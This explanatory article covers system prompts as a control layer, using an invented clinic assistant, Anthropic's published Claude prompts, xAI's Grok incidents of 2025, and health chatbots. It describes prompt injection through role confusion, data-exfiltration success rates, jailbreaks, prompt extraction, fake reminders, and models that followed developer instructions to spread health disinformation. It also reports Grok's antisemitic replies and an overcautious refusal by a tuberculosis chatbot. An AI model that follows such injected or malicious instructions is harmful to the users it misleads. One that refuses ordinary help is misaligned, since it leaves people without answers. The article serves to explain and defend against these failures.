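# System prompts as a control layer in products built on language models

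## What a system prompt is and where it sits among a product's controls

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to set how the model behaves in a product. The developer is the person or organization that builds the product. The model provider is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Google. Developers often pay to use a provider's model over the internet and write a system prompt that makes it act as a tutor, a shop assistant or a clinic's receptionist. The product's users seldom see the system prompt.

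System prompts began as a thinly documented option in OpenAI's programming interface. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a rough consensus that has since formed that the instructions apply throughout the conversation and override anything in other messages that conflicts with them. Developers use them for background facts, output format, personality, content policy and security warnings. Mu and colleagues gathered prompts from two public catalogues of custom assistants and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. They count an instruction as a guardrail if an observer could mark a reply as passing or failing it, so "respond only in English" counts and "respond humorously" does not. One prompt with seven guardrails has the model play a duck in Baltimore's harbour that may answer only in quacks and actions and must guard a secret until the user types an exact phrase.

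Elsewhere, "guardrail" can also mean a filter or a permission. A restriction that exists only as text in the model's input is a prompt-level rule.

According to OpenAI's API reference, "developer messages" replaced "system messages" starting with its o1 models. OpenAI now reserves the name "system message" for text that it supplies itself, but people still commonly call the developer's text the system prompt.

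### An invented example

Suppose a clinic puts an assistant on its website to handle appointments. Its system prompt might run to eight lines.

| Line | Text | Kind of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are the appointment assistant of Hillside Clinic. Write in short, friendly sentences. | Tone |
| 2 | Help patients book, move and cancel appointments. | Scope |
| 3 | If a patient asks about anything else, give the number of the front desk. | Scope |
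| 4 | Do not offer a diagnosis or comment on any medicine or dose. | Restriction |
| 5 | Do not promise an appointment with a particular doctor. | Restriction |
| 6 | If a patient mentions chest pain or trouble breathing, stop booking and tell them to call the emergency number. | Escalation rule |
| 7 | If a patient asks for a human, hand the conversation to the front desk. | Escalation rule |
| 8 | Look up and discuss only the appointments of the patient who has signed in. | Data access rule |

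An escalation rule specifies when the assistant must stop advising and send the user to a clinician, an emergency service or a member of staff. The labels in the right-hand column are for human readers and are not in the model's input. All eight lines appear there simply as English sentences near the top, although failing to follow line 1 produces a curt reply and failing to follow line 8 could reveal to a stranger that a neighbour is seeing an oncologist.

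### From the patient's message to the reply

A signed-in patient types, "Can I move my Thursday appointment to next week?" The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, first builds a list of messages containing the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question, in that order. If the product has a search function, the application may also fetch a document, such as the clinic's holiday timetable, and add it. The application, not the model, gives each message a role that records its source. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool (OpenAI, 2025).

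Next, a small program converts the list into a single sequence of tokens. A token is a number that represents a word, a piece of a word, or a structural marker. OpenAI documents the scheme for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download: token 200006 opens a message, the name of the role follows, token 200008 marks the start of the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The sequence ends with an assistant message that the application has opened and left empty.

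The model's job is to continue that sequence. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until a stop token comes up. Written out, with t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply:

P(reply | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × P(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

The system prompt, the patient's question and the holiday timetable are all inside "input". The formula has no separate slot for rules.

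The assistant needs the calendar to answer the patient, but the model has no connection to it and can only write a request. The developer lists the available functions in the input, and the model may generate the name of one and its arguments, followed by a token that signals a call. Generation then stops. The application reads the request, runs the function, adds the result to the sequence as a tool message and submits the whole sequence again. In OpenAI's worked example, a question about the weather in San Francisco takes two passes through the model. The second input contains everything from the first, plus the model's reasoning, its request and the function's result, which reports sunshine and 20 degrees.

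The model's text has no effect on the calendar until another program acts on it. The application controls what happens between the model's request and its execution, so a programmer can add a check there to inspect the request and block it.

### Why role markers carry weight

A system prompt takes precedence because the provider trained the model on conversations that contain role markers and favoured replies that gave the system prompt priority. These markers are entries in the model's vocabulary, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model "learns to parse". The order of priority, from the provider's instructions down to outside content, is called the instruction hierarchy. Software engineers often compare this precedence to privilege in an operating system, where an ordinary user's program cannot touch an administrator's files,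 but an operating system enforces privilege in code rather than through training.

The markers are largely a matter of convention, and each model family has its own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that the same role corresponds to entirely different token sequences depending on the template used in training. The number of roles varies too. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Google's Gemma line, gives four, while OpenAI has five. Developers also choose which texts to assign to which role. According to *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the team behind the language model PLaMo 2 considered tasks that consist of an instruction and some material to work on. They could have put the instruction in the place of a system prompt and the material in the user's message, but they instead treated the instruction as the user's message and the material as context. OpenAI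 warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format it was trained on.

Mu and colleagues write that precedence is "not directly programmed but learned", so it is open to accidental error and deliberate manipulation.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well role markers work in several models. They wrapped passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical across roles, the classifier could only pick up the effect of the markers. They then gave it text written like a user's request but placed inside the markers for tool output. If the markers alone determined how the model represented the text's role, the classifier should have given tool output a probability near 100 per cent. Across four models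 it gave between about 9 and 20 per cent, so the text's style affected that representation more than its markers did.

This confusion, measured in a model's internal activity, also tracked its behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. But when Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested complied in only 0 to 2 per cent of runs, and the worst in 26 per cent. They attribute the low rates to models having memorised familiar attacks, and cite studies in which persistent human attackers succeeded nearly every time. That explanation seems plausible, though their experiments support it less directly than they support the finding about style.

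Line 8 of the clinic's prompt works differently from a line of code in the booking software. The code compares the patient number on a record with the signed-in patient's number and always returns nothing if they differ, however the request is worded. Line 8 is not executed this way. It is part of the model's input and shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, usually a long way in the right direction. But the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a value above zero, including those that would break line 8. Many products discard the least likely tokens before picking one, but they do so by rank, without checking whether a token would break a rule.

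Small failure rates add up over many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that line 8 held in 99.9 per cent of the conversations that tested it. A curious patient who tried once would almost certainly fail to get past it, but someone who made a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a person who fails can reword the request.

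### The layers of control

The system prompt is one of several control layers in a product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. A typical product has five layers, counting outward from the model.

The innermost layer is the model itself, with the habits it learned in training. Only the provider can change a model that it keeps on its own servers, but anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain one that is free to download. Retraining is slow. OpenAI says it usually writes its Model Spec to run up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. It gives several reasons why the two differ: training can lag behind a new edition, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it never covers every situation, and a model may give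 the right answers in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

**The provider's rules** apply to everyone who uses the model. The 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them, not even OpenAI through a system message. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and a set of defaults that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. The clinic's prompt is a developer instruction, so it can narrow what the assistant discusses but cannot permit anything the levels above it forbid.

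Only the provider can edit these rules, and OpenAI does so often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August 2026 that covered several topics, including teenagers and unsupported premises. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this update revised the guidance on conflicting instructions. It describes an order in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer within what both leave open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

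After a new edition of the document comes out, the models take time to reflect it. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models did not yet fully do so. The provider can act faster by inserting its own system message into the input, and the developer may not know it is there.

The developer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, and because the application sends the text with each request, a change takes effect from the next message. No other layer is as easy for a non-programmer to change. Providers also use prompt edits as quick repairs. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on instructions of this kind. Researchers in that literature cite ease of editing as a benefit, but some warn that a prompt can be readable without its effects being predictable, and describe writing prompts as largely trial and error.

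Regulators have noticed that system prompts are easy to read. Neumann and colleagues discuss a US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which treat system prompts as something a government can inspect or constrain. They object that regulating the text does not guarantee the behaviour. They add that, in practice, a reply can reflect instructions from the provider, the developer and the user, none of whom can see everything the others wrote.

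**Filters.** A filter is a separate program or model that checks the main model's input or output and can block it. The provider or the developer may run one, and each can usually adjust its own about as fast as any other software setting. The main advantage of a filter is that it works even when the main model has ignored its prompt. But a list of banned drug names would catch only some breaches of line 4 and would miss a reply that says "the little white pill". A filter that is a trained model handles paraphrase better, but its judgments are also learned, and some will be wrong.

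**Infrastructure-level controls** are limits that software or people enforce outside the model, such as account permissions, database filters, checks on function calls, network isolation and required human approval. The developer's engineers or the clinic's IT department can change them in an afternoon or over several weeks, depending on how the organisation reviews software changes. A patient cannot change them by typing, and neither can the model unless someone has given it a function for doing so. A common principle for setting them is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

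### Ways round a prompt-level rule

Prompt injection is input that the model treats as an instruction against the developer's intent. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives inside other material, such as a document, a web page or a message altered in transit. The clinic's assistant would be exposed to indirect injection if it processed referral letters, since a letter can contain a sentence addressed to the assistant. The Model Spec gives such material no authority by default, but a model applies that principle only as reliably as it has learned to.

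A jailbreak is a request framed to make the model produce what its training or rules forbid. The term overlaps with direct injection. Ye and colleagues class a jailbreak as prompt injection only when it imitates a source with more authority than the user, and many jailbreaks don't.

Prompt extraction means getting a model to disclose its system prompt. Neumann and colleagues note that most providers keep their prompts confidential and that many models have instructions not to reveal them. Those instructions are also prompt-level rules. Mu and colleagues assembled 651 prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store using two existing public collections of extracted prompts. It is safer for developers to assume that a determined user can read the prompt, and to keep passwords and private data out of it.

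All of these work on text, and what they can do depends on the product's other controls. If line 8 is the clinic's only protection for other patients' records, a successful injection exposes those records. If the booking system returns only the signed-in patient's appointments, the same injection may produce a strange reply, but it cannot expose other patients' records because the application never received them.

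Line 6 is harder to convert. Deciding whether "my chest feels tight" calls for an ambulance takes a judgement about language and medicine, which has to come from the model, a filter or a nurse. Permissions govern data and actions, but much of a clinic's worry is about what the assistant says. A prompt-level rule makes a behaviour likely, whereas an infrastructure-level control makes an action impossible, provided the control's own code is sound and there is no other path to the action.

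## General assistants: Claude's published prompt and the 2025 changes to Grok's

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes system prompts from its own consumer apps. It began in August 2024 with prompts for three models, a release that Willison (2024) welcomed in *Anthropic Release Notes*, a post on his software blog. Anthropic is both the model provider and the developer of these apps, so its prompt does the same job as the invented clinic's eight lines, but it is several thousand words long.

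One of the newest entries, for Claude Opus 5, is dated 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is an Indonesian-language documentation page, but the prompt on it is in English. Most of the prompt's contents fall into four groups, and the style of instruction varies within each.

| Group | Style of instruction | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Product facts | Plain statement | "Claude's product knowledge ends here" |
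| Tone and format | Condition | "Claude never curses unless the person asks or curses a lot themselves" |
| Tone and format | Reason given | Claude avoids "genuinely" and "honestly", "which come off as disingenuous" |
| Restrictions | Flat prohibition | "Claude does not provide information for creating harmful substances or weapons" |
| Restrictions | Condition | "This applies only when the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child" |
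| Distressed users | Reason given | "because a fluent and on-topic response can still cause harm" |
| Distressed users | Short example | Claude names one eating-disorder helpline over another that "has been permanently disconnected" |

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic supplies many of the product facts in the prompt because the model cannot have learned them in training. It puts the limit of Opus 5's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026. On 12 June, it suspended access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Users may ask about the suspension, so the prompt gives the dates and instructs the model to confirm them. Such facts quickly become outdated, and between the entries of 30 October and 9 November, Anthropic updated the names of its latest models and removed "LLM R&D" from the areas in which Fable has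 additional safety measures.

The tone instructions call for warmth, brevity and no more than one question per reply. They vary by model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has an entry of the same date for an older model, which must write reports and explanations without bullet points unless the user asks for a list. Opus 5 may use lists wherever they make complicated content clearer. The most likely reason is that the two models had different tendencies after training.

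Anthropic begins the restrictions by telling Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm. The child-safety rules come next, with "NEVER" and "MUST NOT" in capitals. To counter some ways round the weapons rule, Anthropic tells Claude to apply it whatever purpose the user states, and to judge the conversation as a whole so that nobody can collect a weapon design in small steps. These clauses probably make such evasions less successful, but they are still prompt-level rules, and the model has to recognise that a request fits the description.

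The rule on children's over-the-counter medicines reads more like a procedure. If the user has given neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. If web search is available, Claude looks up the product's label and checks it against an official copy. Without search, it gives no dose from memory and refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The procedure starts only if the user says the medicine is for a child, and it exempts health professionals asking for work. In a general chat app, this information usually comes from what the user types, but a hospital could take the child's weight and the nurse's role from its records.

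Anthropic puts a distressed user's wellbeing ahead of the task. If someone shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should not give specific diet or exercise numbers anywhere else in the conversation. If someone mentions distress and asks for information about bridges or medications that could be used for self-harm, Claude should withhold it and respond to the distress. Claude should not ask safety-assessment questions of a person who may be in crisis.

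Under line 6 of the clinic's prompt, the assistant must stop booking and give the emergency number. Under Anthropic's looser equivalent, Claude "can offer resources directly" when a person is clearly in crisis. This leaves room for judgement across a wide range of conversations, but it also makes a failure harder to define.

Anthropic can also add text partway through a conversation. It may send Claude a reminder when a classifier detects certain content or another condition applies, and it attaches at least one kind of reminder to the end of the user's message. Because a user could type a fake reminder, Anthropic tells Claude that real ones never reduce its restrictions and that it should be wary of any that would. If Claude follows this rule, a fake reminder can make it more cautious but not less.

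Opus 5's prompt contains no full worked example of an exchange, but the 1 September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 does. Anthropic published that prompt in English on a Korean page, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026). In the example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, a protected character, declines in one sentence and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead. Anthropic then briefly explains why that reply is right.

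Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, typed the parent's request into the app and received almost the same reply, including the axolotl. This suggests that the model can copy an example's details along with its principle, but a single trial with the example's exact words provides little evidence about other requests. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that examples "tend to constrain" the newest models, and that Anthropic had cut 80 per cent of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

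### What comes from training, and what developers get

Much of Claude's behaviour does not depend on this prompt. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* describes a long document that a user, Richard Weiss, reconstructed from the outputs of Claude 4.5 Opus. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. It covers the model's character and values and ranks its priorities, with safety and human oversight first. It also sets limits that no instruction should override, including a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction. Weiss concluded that the text was stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than supplied in a prompt.

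The same document says Claude should treat a developer's instructions like those of a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted employer". A developer can therefore tell Claude to answer only questions about code, for example, and its training makes it likely to comply.

Developers who use Claude through the API (programming interface) get the trained model without the apps' prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the published prompts do not apply to the API. If the clinic built its assistant on Opus 5, the assistant would have the trained refusals but not the procedure for children's medicines. The clinic would have to write its own procedure or keep the assistant away from the subject, as line 4 does.

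In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the app's prompt than through the API without a system prompt, both in single messages and over several turns. Because Anthropic was testing its own product, this is better evidence that such instructions help than of how another developer's prompt would perform.

Anthropic also uses filters for some of the same subjects. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable, the widely available one, has stricter classifiers, which block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks. When they block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and says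 the safeguards are as robust as before.

Opus 5 is one of the models that answer in Fable's place when the filter blocks a request, so its prompt includes a notice explaining the switch in case the user is confused. The prompt also forbids work on malicious code, a subject the filter covers too.

Anthropic does not publish everything that its apps send to the model. According to its index page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the versions used in other chats private. Willison found another gap when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt no longer mentioned the tool, but the model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to text that the app adds when particular features are on. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence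 by itself, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

The published text is still useful, because anyone can compare versions. Willison keeps the prompts in a dated version history, like those programmers use for code. He used it to show that Anthropic had added a long passage forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics and dropped one on warning abusive users before ending the chat. He suspects that a lawsuit by music publishers, in the news days earlier, prompted the lyrics rule.

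### Grok in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Like Anthropic, xAI is both provider and developer. Grok has its own app and an account on the social network X, where users can mention it under a post and receive a public reply. Because it answers in public, a fault in its prompt becomes visible to outsiders within hours.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right, in replies to unrelated questions. The Associated Press reported that it did so under posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave it a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" It again replied about "white genocide", and she concluded that someone had written the answer in.

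xAI largely confirmed this in a statement the next day. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the change violated its policies and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person. The replies stopped within the day, and most of them disappeared from X.

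In a smaller case in February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reversed it.

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also said it would add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

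### Grok in July 2025

On 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, The Verge reported. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic tropes about people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed posts, suspended Grok's text replies and deleted the new line. It also said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, which sounds like an output filter.

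On 12 July, xAI apologised and attributed the bot's behaviour to an update to the code upstream of it. According to xAI, the update brought back a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed active for 16 hours. The company said the language model itself had not changed. To readers of the public prompt, the obvious cause had been its line about political incorrectness.

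xAI said it had run experiments to find the cause, removing parts of the instructions and observing the results. It blamed three lines that instructed Grok to speak bluntly, without fear of offending people who are politically correct; to reflect the tone and context of the post; and to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its other values and to echo hateful views that users had expressed earlier in the same thread.

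That account doesn't explain everything. Angus Johnston, a historian quoted by TechCrunch, pointed out that Grok initiated one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigotry. Nobody outside xAI could repeat its experiments on the system as it stood that day, so the 6 July line may also have contributed. Under either explanation, a few sentences in the model's input affected Grok's behaviour.

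xAI removed the retired code, reworked the system around it and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. Days later it edited prompts again, this time for its new model, Grok 4. Asked for its surname, the model had searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" jokes. Asked for its opinion, it had sometimes looked up what Musk thought. The repair told it to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

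### Treating a prompt like code

Most software companies don't let one person change a live product without review. A second programmer reads the change, automated tests run on it, a small share of users often gets it first, and the company keeps the old version so it can restore it. An edit to a system prompt can affect just as many people just as quickly, but the prompt looks like ordinary prose, so a company may treat the edit as lightly as a change to a help page.

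The May incident mainly concerns who has permission to change the prompt. xAI already had a review process, and someone bypassed it. A written policy requiring employees to seek review has the same weakness as a prompt-level rule, because it works only if it is followed. Software that blocks a prompt's release until a second person approves it is an infrastructure-level control applied to the company's own staff.

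In July, according to xAI, the harmful lines entered through a change to the program that assembles the model's input, so a reviewer who read only the current prompt file could have approved it without seeing them. The test therefore has to run on the complete input the model will receive. It should include ordinary posts as well as hostile ones, since a post about baseball would have revealed the problem with the May change.

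These checks catch mistakes and unauthorised edits. They offer no protection when the developer wants the harmful behaviour.

### An experiment with health disinformation

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi and colleagues tested that situation by acting as a malicious developer. Through the providers' APIs, they gave five models system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly, in a convincing scientific style and with references that looked reputable. They then asked each model ten health questions twice, for 100 answers in all.

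| Model | Answers containing disinformation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 of 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 20 |

Of the 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation. The false claims included that vaccines are linked to autism, that HIV is airborne, that diets can cure cancer and that 5G causes infertility. Modi and colleagues also showed that someone could build a similar chatbot without the API by using the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue of custom assistants.

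The instructions came from the developer's position, so no one had to trick the models during a conversation, and four of the five complied every time. A person using such a chatbot would see an ordinary health assistant. A dishonest clinic can use the same precedence that helps an honest one keep its assistant on topic. Neumann and colleagues found the same concern in the technical literature, where some researchers report that a particular system prompt can be enough to jailbreak a model.

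Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower figure suggests that a provider's training can limit what a developer's instructions make a model do, but the figure is rough. Eight failures in 20 answers are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds, and asking each question twice makes the sample less varied than it looks. The experiment shows that the attack worked widely on the commercial models of the time, but all five models have newer successors, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed today.

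### What governments ask to see

If a few lines of a system prompt can have this much effect, governments have reason to want to read them. Neumann and colleagues searched for official documents that deal explicitly with system-level instructions and found only eight. They examined one approach from the United States and one from the European Union in detail.

In the United States, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, allows federal agencies to procure only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. A vendor may demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. The order does not apply to what companies sell to the public.

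In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on applying the order, which gave federal agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must at least obtain general documentation, such as a model card, a short public description of a model and its tests that usually omits the system prompt. Depending on the planned use, an agency may ask for more under four headings: training, evaluations, controls added for an organisation, and changes by third parties. The memorandum mentions system prompts under every heading except evaluations. Disclosure of the prompt therefore remains optional, and the memorandum does not clearly require anyone to test what the prompt does.

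The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, two days after Grok's antisemitic posts. Providers can choose to sign the Code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Those that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The obligations have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

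The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under this chapter, the provider should supply a specification that sets out the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt. The model's evaluators should receive this specification too. xAI signed only this chapter. Anthropic publishes its system prompt, but the Code does not require providers to do so.

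Neumann and colleagues object that both instruments assume that a reader can infer the developer's intent from a prompt and can then predict how the model will behave. In their review of the research, neither assumption held reliably. A regulator who relies on the text may have a "false sense of control", believing that a risk has been dealt with when no one has measured the model's behaviour.

The objection is stronger against the American memorandum, which leaves prompts out of its section on evaluations. Under the Code, the model's testers at least get the prompt, but the Code does not require a version history, a change log or a new evaluation when the provider edits the prompt. It also has no procedure for the layers of instructions that different companies may add.

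The Grok incidents show how much those omissions could matter. Both faulty sets of instructions were live for less than a day, so a document filed with a regulator the month before would not have described either. xAI said the harmful lines in July came from retired text that a program had put back, while readers were looking at the prompt on GitHub. Modi's experiment raises the further problem that a provider can disclose its own prompt in full and still supply the model to a developer who writes a harmful one.

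Disclosure has some value. Public prompts let reporters spot the 6 July line and let Willison see which rules Anthropic had dropped. Neumann and colleagues accept disclosure as a starting point for evaluation, as long as it does not replace evidence of behaviour.

Some of the other documents they found come closer to supplying that evidence. In a trial of language models for assessing procurement applications, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency plans to put its prompts under change control along with its models and data. Singapore's 2025 draft guidance on testing applications proposes checking how a system prompt affects behaviour such as disclosing data and filtering too much.

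## Rules written into clinical assistants: a Parkinson's chatbot in public use

Hospitals, charities and researchers who build health assistants tend to give them the same few rules. The assistant must not diagnose or suggest a dose or a change of treatment. It should answer only from sources that the developer has approved, repeat a disclaimer, stay on its subject, and send the user to a clinician or an emergency service if something is seriously wrong. Lines 3, 4 and 6 of the invented clinic's prompt include many of these rules.

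PARK, a web tool that screens people for Parkinson's disease, offers a short example. Parkinson's is a progressive neurological disorder that affects movement, among much else. The user records three tasks on a webcam: smiling, tapping finger and thumb together, and reading a sentence aloud. Neural networks then estimate the chance that the person has the disease. Islam, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings*, describe a chatbot that helps the user understand the result and find a neurologist or a support group. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and has four prohibitions:

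- no answers to questions about medications or treatment plans
- no interpretation of symptoms as a medical diagnosis
- no clinic-specific or time-sensitive information
- no off-topic conversation

When a question falls under one of these, the chatbot links to a source such as the Parkinson's Foundation, an American charity. It also repeats that PARK is a screening tool and that health decisions belong with a qualified clinician.

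Islam and colleagues enforced all four prohibitions through "a structured prompt", but they used a separate software check for the screening result. The software runs the screening model many times with random parts of it switched off, and withholds the result if the spread of answers covers both "has Parkinson's" and "does not". Nothing the user types to the chatbot affects this check.

They assessed the chatbot by surveying its users. *Remote AI Screening for Parkinson's Disease* (Islam, Adnan and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reported mixed views on using it, with an average score of 2.05 out of 3. Such scores measure whether people want to talk to the chatbot, so one that broke its rule on medicines might well have scored higher.

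### What each rule is for

PARK's chatbot must not diagnose because the tool's error rate is too high. In three test groups, the tool wrongly flagged between about 22 and 29 per cent of the sessions recorded by people without the disease. The chatbot talks to users straight after their results, and if it told one of them "you have Parkinson's", it would be presenting an uncertain estimate as a diagnosis.

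*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for health assistants that patients use directly, fails a conversation outright if the assistant definitively diagnoses a serious condition, advises a patient to stop a prescribed medicine without a clinician's approval, or recommends a harmful combination of drugs. A ban on treatment advice addresses the last two harms.

Developers set different limits on what chatbots may say about medicines. PARK's chatbot avoids the subject. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes checks for mental-health chatbots that two clinicians helped write. Under these checks, a chatbot may name and explain a medicine but never give a dose or an instruction for taking it. This ban is narrower, and a reviewer can check it fairly easily by looking for doses and instructions.

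*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers were trying to prevent "over-deflection", the habit of sending users elsewhere when they need an answer. "Ask your clinician" is usually a safe answer for a patient at home, but it doesn't help a midwife in the middle of a delivery, because the midwife is the clinician. The prompt lets the assistant name standard first-line drugs and doses, with a caveat about the formulary (the official list of medicines), but still bans invented doses. It also tells the assistant to give concrete clinical guidance before advice on referral.

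Some clinical prompts mostly list things the chatbot should do. *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* describes a chatbot for patients who look after their own PICC, a long catheter that runs from the arm to a large vein near the heart. Its seven directives include listening with empathy, asking follow-up questions, warning clearly about dangerous behaviour and assessing whether a clinician needs to intervene. PARK's developers did not let their chatbot make that last kind of judgement. Another directive is to "answer strictly according to medical principles". An observer would struggle to judge whether a reply passes or fails that directive, and Mu and colleagues used that test to decide what counts as a guardrail.

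The rule on approved sources guards against made-up answers. The Parkinson's Foundation's *Ask PAM User Guide* describes a chat tool that draws on the charity's own material and connects people with human support when they need it. A trial protocol for surgical patients, *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, is stricter and requires the system to retrieve an expert-reviewed entry before it answers. If the match is too weak, or the question involves a diagnosis, a change of medicine or an emergency symptom, the patient gets a standard reply that points to a doctor, a nurse or the emergency service.

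A rule requiring a disclaimer is the easiest to add and probably the least protective. The disclaimer reminds readers to consult a professional but doesn't correct errors in the advice next to it.

Off-topic rules keep an assistant to the subjects its sources cover, but they can conflict with the emergency rule. The tuberculosis assistant *TBAid* uses a keyword filter and a prompt to reject questions on other subjects. When a user asked for the symptoms of a heart attack, it declined, advised anyone with concerns to see a healthcare provider immediately, and then listed the symptoms of tuberculosis, which include chest pain. A frightened user could mistake these for the symptoms of a heart attack. The invented clinic's prompt has a similar weakness, because chest pain falls under both line 6 and line 3, which sends other subjects to the front desk, and the developer has not specified which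 takes priority.

Emergency rules address the concern that experts raise most often. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a literature review, found concerns about crises and suicidal users in 20 articles, more than for any other issue. In one example, a tester posing as a child reported a rape, and the chatbot answered that this showed how much the child cared about connection. The clinicians' checks in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* require a recognised crisis resource in every reply to a person in crisis or at risk of self-harm. Some developers take the decision away from the model. Fixed triggers bypass the model in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), and keywords suspend it in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*.

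### Stated purpose and medical device law

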